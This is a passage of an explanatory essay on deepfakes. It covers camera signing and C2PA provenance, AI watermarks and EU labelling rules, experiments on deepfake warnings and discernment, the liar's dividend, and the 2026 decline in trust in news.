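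Goodfellow also conceded that a state security agency could probably defeat the system, either by planting a key of its choice at the manufacturer or by breaking open a chip to learn its key. He mentioned Truepic, a startup that was already authenticating images, and doubted that its methods could stop a state. He argued that signing would make faking much harder for people with fewer resources, and "for most of us it would be okay". That seems reasonable for the earlier bribery clip. A signature would have done much less to settle the argument over the missile that hit the Iranian school, because the video came from a government with an interest in the answer.

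The protection against ordinary forgers depends on the phone's software as well as its chip. If a software flaw let owners sign files the camera had not recorded, they could fake a recording without stealing a key. The manufacturer could revoke the affected phones' certificates, but that would also cast doubt on genuine recordings from those phones.

The best-known standard for such records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its records are called Content Credentials. The standard covers editing as well as recording, which Goodfellow's brief sketch did not. An editing program can add a signed entry describing what it changed, so a newspaper can crop a photograph without losing the record of where it came from.

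Social media makes this difficult because shrinking or compressing a video changes its hash, so viewers can no longer check the phone's signature against the copy they see. The platform would have to check the original at upload and then pass on the result. Viewers would rely on the platform as well as the phone, and if the platform discarded the record, they would see an ordinary unsigned video.

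### Honest people without signing phones

If viewers come to expect signatures, they may stop believing people who can't provide them. The bribery example shows how large this effect could be. As before, the viewer starts at 10%, the chance of a clip surfacing is 50% if the minister took the bribe, and it is 10% if he didn't. Suppose also that forgers manage to get a valid signature on one fake in ten. Her belief then depends on how many genuine clips carry signatures:

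| Share of genuine clips that are signed | Her belief after a signed clip | Her belief after an unsigned clip |
|---|---|---|
| None, because signing doesn't exist | – | 36% |
| 20% | 53% | 33% |
| 80% | 82% | 11% |

In the last row, an unsigned clip has almost no effect on her, even if it shows a real bribe that a witness filmed on an old phone. The same clip would have persuaded her somewhat before signing existed. Some witnesses won't be able to afford a signing phone. Others may turn signing off because a signature that identifies the phone could help the police find its owner. These are often the people who, as Rini argued, most needed video to be believed.

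The 80% figure is an average, and the viewer should instead use the figure for people in the witness's position. If hardly anyone in the witness's town owns a signing phone, the lack of a signature is very weak evidence that the clip is fake. The viewer can also look for other evidence. Amnesty International can still check the landscape, a news agency can still vouch for the witness, and Goodfellow expected people to look for a signature "or have some other mechanism". This approach works well for a careful investigator, but less well for a viewer in another country who doesn't know what phones people in that town carry, especially if the minister keeps pointing out that the clip is unsigned.

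### Marking what AI makes

Signing real recordings is easy to confuse with watermarking AI output. A watermark is a pattern, usually invisible, that a company adds to the images or videos its AI system generates so that software can recognise them later. Finding a watermark is good evidence that AI made or altered the file, but a file without one may still be fake, because many fakes come from systems that don't add watermarks and people can sometimes remove them.

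Lin and colleagues warn that platforms which adopt watermarks or labels, including C2PA's, could lead users to assume that unmarked content is trustworthy, so people may accept a fake because it has no watermark. Signatures may cause the opposite mistake, where people reject a real video because it isn't signed.

European law now concentrates on AI output. Since 2 August 2026, it has required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated or altered content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin explains that the duty to disclose a deepfake falls on those who use AI professionally. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover, according to The Next Web's *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (2026). The Commission has also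 published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* (2026). Goodfellow proposed that phones and cameras sign genuine recordings, but these rules don't require manufacturers to add that feature.

The rules should make honest uses of AI easier to recognise, but someone who fakes a video of a bribe to ruin a minister is unlikely to label it. The marks may also become less informative as AI editing spreads. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes a future in which most media will contain some AI alterations. A mark that only records the use of AI would then appear on both the fake bribe video and a genuine video brightened with AI.

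## Scepticism, critical thinking and trust in news

Signatures and labels help only if viewers pay attention to them. In 2017 Goodfellow urged people to be more sceptical, and in 2018 he also recommended speech and debate classes, because he doubted that technology alone could solve the problem. He told MIT Technology Review that debaters compete against another student and have to think about "how to craft misleading claims" as well as how to make true ones persuasive. Presumably someone who has built a misleading case will recognise one more easily.

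On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, Goodfellow predicted a "bumpy cultural transition" as people discovered that very realistic video and audio could be fake. He worried much more about the next few years than about the world 20 years ahead, when he thought most people would expect a signature or some other proof of authenticity.

The two positions are compatible, though they may look like a change of mind about technology. In 2018 Goodfellow had ruled out only a *purely* technological solution, and signing also depends on viewers. Even if a phone signs everything it records, the signatures have no effect on viewers who believe unsigned videos just as readily, so somebody has to teach them to expect a signature.

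The skill he wanted people to have did change. Debating trains students to examine a claim and the argument for it, while looking for a signature means asking where a recording came from. A debater would find no bad argument in a fake clip of a minister taking a bribe. When Lex Fridman asked him how he would prove that he wasn't a robot, Goodfellow replied that it was "incredibly hard" to prove something real from its content alone, and that doing so required "a separate channel". Debating classes could teach students to ask for that sort of proof, but only if the teacher made them defend their evidence as well as their reasoning.

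### Believing less and judging better

Scepticism is a general reluctance to believe. Discernment is the gap between how often a person believes real items and how often they believe fake ones. For example, a viewer might believe 80% of the real clips she sees and 40% of the fakes, a gap of 40 points. After reading an alarming article about deepfakes, she believes 60% of real clips and 20% of fakes. She has become more sceptical, but her discernment hasn't improved because the gap is still 40 points.

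Whether the article has done her any good depends on how many fakes she meets. If a mistake means either rejecting a real clip or believing a fake, her mistakes per 1,000 clips are:

| Clips she sees | Mistakes before the article | Mistakes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 900 real, 100 fake | 220 | 380 |
| 500 real, 500 fake | 300 | 300 |
| 100 real, 900 fake | 380 | 220 |

In the first row, she believes 20 fewer fakes but rejects 180 more real clips. Goodfellow's suggestion that people might stop believing most multimedia makes sense in the last row. Hany Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed online content is fake would put her in the middle row, where the article makes no difference to the total. She can also change rows, for example when she moves from a news agency's website to a feed full of anonymous accounts. Blanket scepticism would be a mistake on the website even if it were right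 for the feed.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Believing one fake video of a bribe could be worse than doubting a dozen real clips of a minister opening hospitals.

### What warnings do

The early experiments on deepfakes took place when convincing fakes were still hard to make. In *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, Vaccari and Chadwick warned of a spiral in which fakes cause uncertainty, which leads to distrust and then to a cynicism that makes people careless about what they share.

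The researchers showed 2,005 people in Britain one of three cuts of the BuzzFeed video in which Jordan Peele voices Barack Obama. Two cuts, 4 and 26 seconds long, ended with Obama apparently insulting Donald Trump, while the full version also revealed the trick. The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump by that insult. About 15% of those who saw the shortest cut said yes, compared with 16% for the longer cut and 17% for the full video, differences small enough to be chance. The deceptive cuts left more people unsure (35% and 37%) than the full video did (28%).

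The evidence for the next step in the spiral is weaker. People who were unsure reported less trust in news on social media, even after the researchers accounted for participants' earlier trust. But a deceptive cut made people only 8.5 percentage points more likely to be unsure, and being unsure was associated with a drop in trust of 0.175 points on a four-point scale. Multiplying the two gives a tiny effect of about 0.015 points. Every participant also watched some version of the deepfake, so the experiment couldn't compare watching it with watching an ordinary video. The headline about "all news media" went well beyond this evidence. Chadwick (2020) explains in *New article* that the newspaper's staff changed the headline just before publication and that it somewhat misrepresented the findings.

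Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger found more outright deception in the United States. Deepfakes convinced over 40% of a representative sample that invented scandals had happened, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Text headlines and audio recordings were about as convincing. These results weaken the case for singling out deepfakes in alarming public warnings, especially if the warnings themselves do harm, but they don't show that deepfakes are harmless.

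In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow describe two online experiments they ran on Americans in 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor posing as a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a face-swapped version. Above the clip, a random half of each group also saw a warning that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said. Everyone then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake, from −3 to 3.

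The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the fake video and 0.73 points for the real one. The difference was not statistically significant, so the warning made people more suspicious without making them better at telling the two apart.

For the second experiment, the researchers used genuine footage from 2002 of the Republican politician Mitt Romney promising to protect a woman's right to choose. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so they had some reason to find the clip odd. Among those who received no warning, 24.2% agreed that it was a deepfake, compared with 34.6% of those who received one. The warning also led to a 14-percentage-point drop in the share who said Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion, although the clip showed him doing so.

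The experiments probably overstate the effect of a single warning in ordinary life, where people usually hear about deepfakes some time before they see a particular video. But people may hear about deepfakes many times. Ternovski and colleagues stress that they tested one alarming message and other ways of informing people might not have the same effect.

### Teaching people what to look for

More specific teaching has given better results. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), short tips about particular visual flaws helped people distinguish deepfake images from real ones without making them more suspicious of real images. The researchers think this was partly because participants judged the pictures without headlines. In an earlier study with similar tips, people judged news headlines and pictures together, so the headlines and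 their existing beliefs could affect their answers.

This improvement in discernment is fairly narrow, because people on social media nearly always see a picture with a claim attached. The tips will also stop working when image generators no longer produce those flaws, and someone who has learned to look for them may then be too confident in a flawless fake. Goodfellow has the same worry about software detectors.

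One of the researchers behind a study of AI-generated video and audio of politicians writes in The Conway Daily Sun that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting these deepfakes. The games are somewhat closer to Goodfellow's debating classes, because the learner has to take part.

None of these experiments tested debating itself, so they give his proposal only indirect support. A fair test would show real and fake clips to students with and without debate training, then compare how much more often each group believed the real clips than the fake ones. Counting only the fakes they caught would give full marks to a student who called everything fake. Debating could also backfire, since someone who has practised arguing either side of any question may be unusually good at finding reasons to reject a genuine video that embarrasses her own party.

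A viewer who correctly identifies a video as fake can still draw a false conclusion from it. For the 2026 midterm elections, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reading his own old social media posts. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny letters in a bottom corner, where many voters might miss them. Those voters could wrongly believe that he had recorded the video, while a voter who noticed the label might wrongly conclude that he had never written the posts. To check, she would have to look up the posts, which is closer to how a debater prepares a case than to examining pixels.

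Spotting a fake doesn't cancel its effect either, as the deepfaked admission of guilt showed, though the effect may not last. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. American participants who saw a deepfake twice thought even less of the politician, but didn't find its claims any more believable. The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week, though that is little help if a fake comes out just before an election.

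### Calling a real recording fake

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that liars gain when the public learns that anyone can fake a video. As the Social Science Research Council explains the idea, growing awareness of deepfakes makes it easier for liars to escape the consequences of real evidence by denouncing it as fake.

People can wrongly dismiss real footage even when no one has lied to them about it. In 2021, police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping to get them thrown off their squad. Video experts later found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the footage, Ternovski and colleagues report. The officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye". That January, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that a video in which he conceded the 2020 election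 was a deepfake, although he had posted it himself.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured how much a politician gains from a false denial. They ran five experiments on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about, or in two of the experiments sometimes watched, real incidents in which former politicians had made offensive remarks. Some then saw an invented reply in which the politician claimed that the story was false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

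When the politician responded to written stories, the two replies raised support by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and political psychologists regard 0.2 as a medium effect. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile.

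The denials failed against video in three of the four tests. In the other, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. These results roughly fit Goodfellow's argument about evidence, which implies that a denial should work only on people who think a fake is reasonably likely. The viewer of the bribery clip could ignore the minister's denial when the chance of a fake was 0.1%, but she should take it seriously at 10%.

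For the same reason, the result for video is the most likely to be out of date. The last of these experiments took place before convincing fake video became cheap to make, and awareness of deepfakes was already growing. In the first experiment with video, 22% of participants had never heard of them, compared with 8% in the second, though different survey companies recruited the two groups. If people now think video is as easy to fake as text, denials may work about as well against both.

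The liar's dividend may depend less on AI than it seems, however. In 2017 the American mayor Jim Fouts dismissed recordings of himself making derogatory remarks about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had authenticated them. Schiff and colleagues found no significant difference in support between politicians who called a story misinformation and those who simply denied it, so mentioning fakes may add little. In one experiment, a reply claiming misinformation raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, but a fact-check rejecting that claim removed the gain.

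### Trust in news

Trust in news around the world has dropped to 37%, a ten-year low, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. The figure comes from the 2026 Digital News Report, for which the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Trust fell in 29 of them, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru.

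The survey can't show that deepfakes were responsible for the falls in trust. The Philippines had the largest fall, of 10 percentage points. Chua (2026), in *Filipino trust in news posts biggest fall*, places this in the context of deep political divisions, sustained attacks on the media, and a shift towards social media, video platforms, online creators and AI tools. Because these were all happening at once, a national average can't show how much each contributed.

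Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem. Video generators are available almost everywhere, yet trust did not fall in 19 of the 48 markets. People there may have seen fewer fakes, but less political conflict could explain both that and why trust didn't fall. A bitter election gives people more reason to make deepfakes and to distrust journalists.

The experiments don't explain the 10-point fall either. The indirect effect Vaccari and Chadwick found was far too small to account for it, and in Schiff and colleagues' studies, a politician's false claim of misinformation did not significantly reduce trust in the media compared with saying nothing. Years of repeated exposure could have a larger effect than a single clip or denial, but a one-off experiment can't measure that.

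Lower trust doesn't necessarily mean worse judgement. The percentage would fall if people stopped believing accurate reports, but it could also fall if they stopped believing only false ones.
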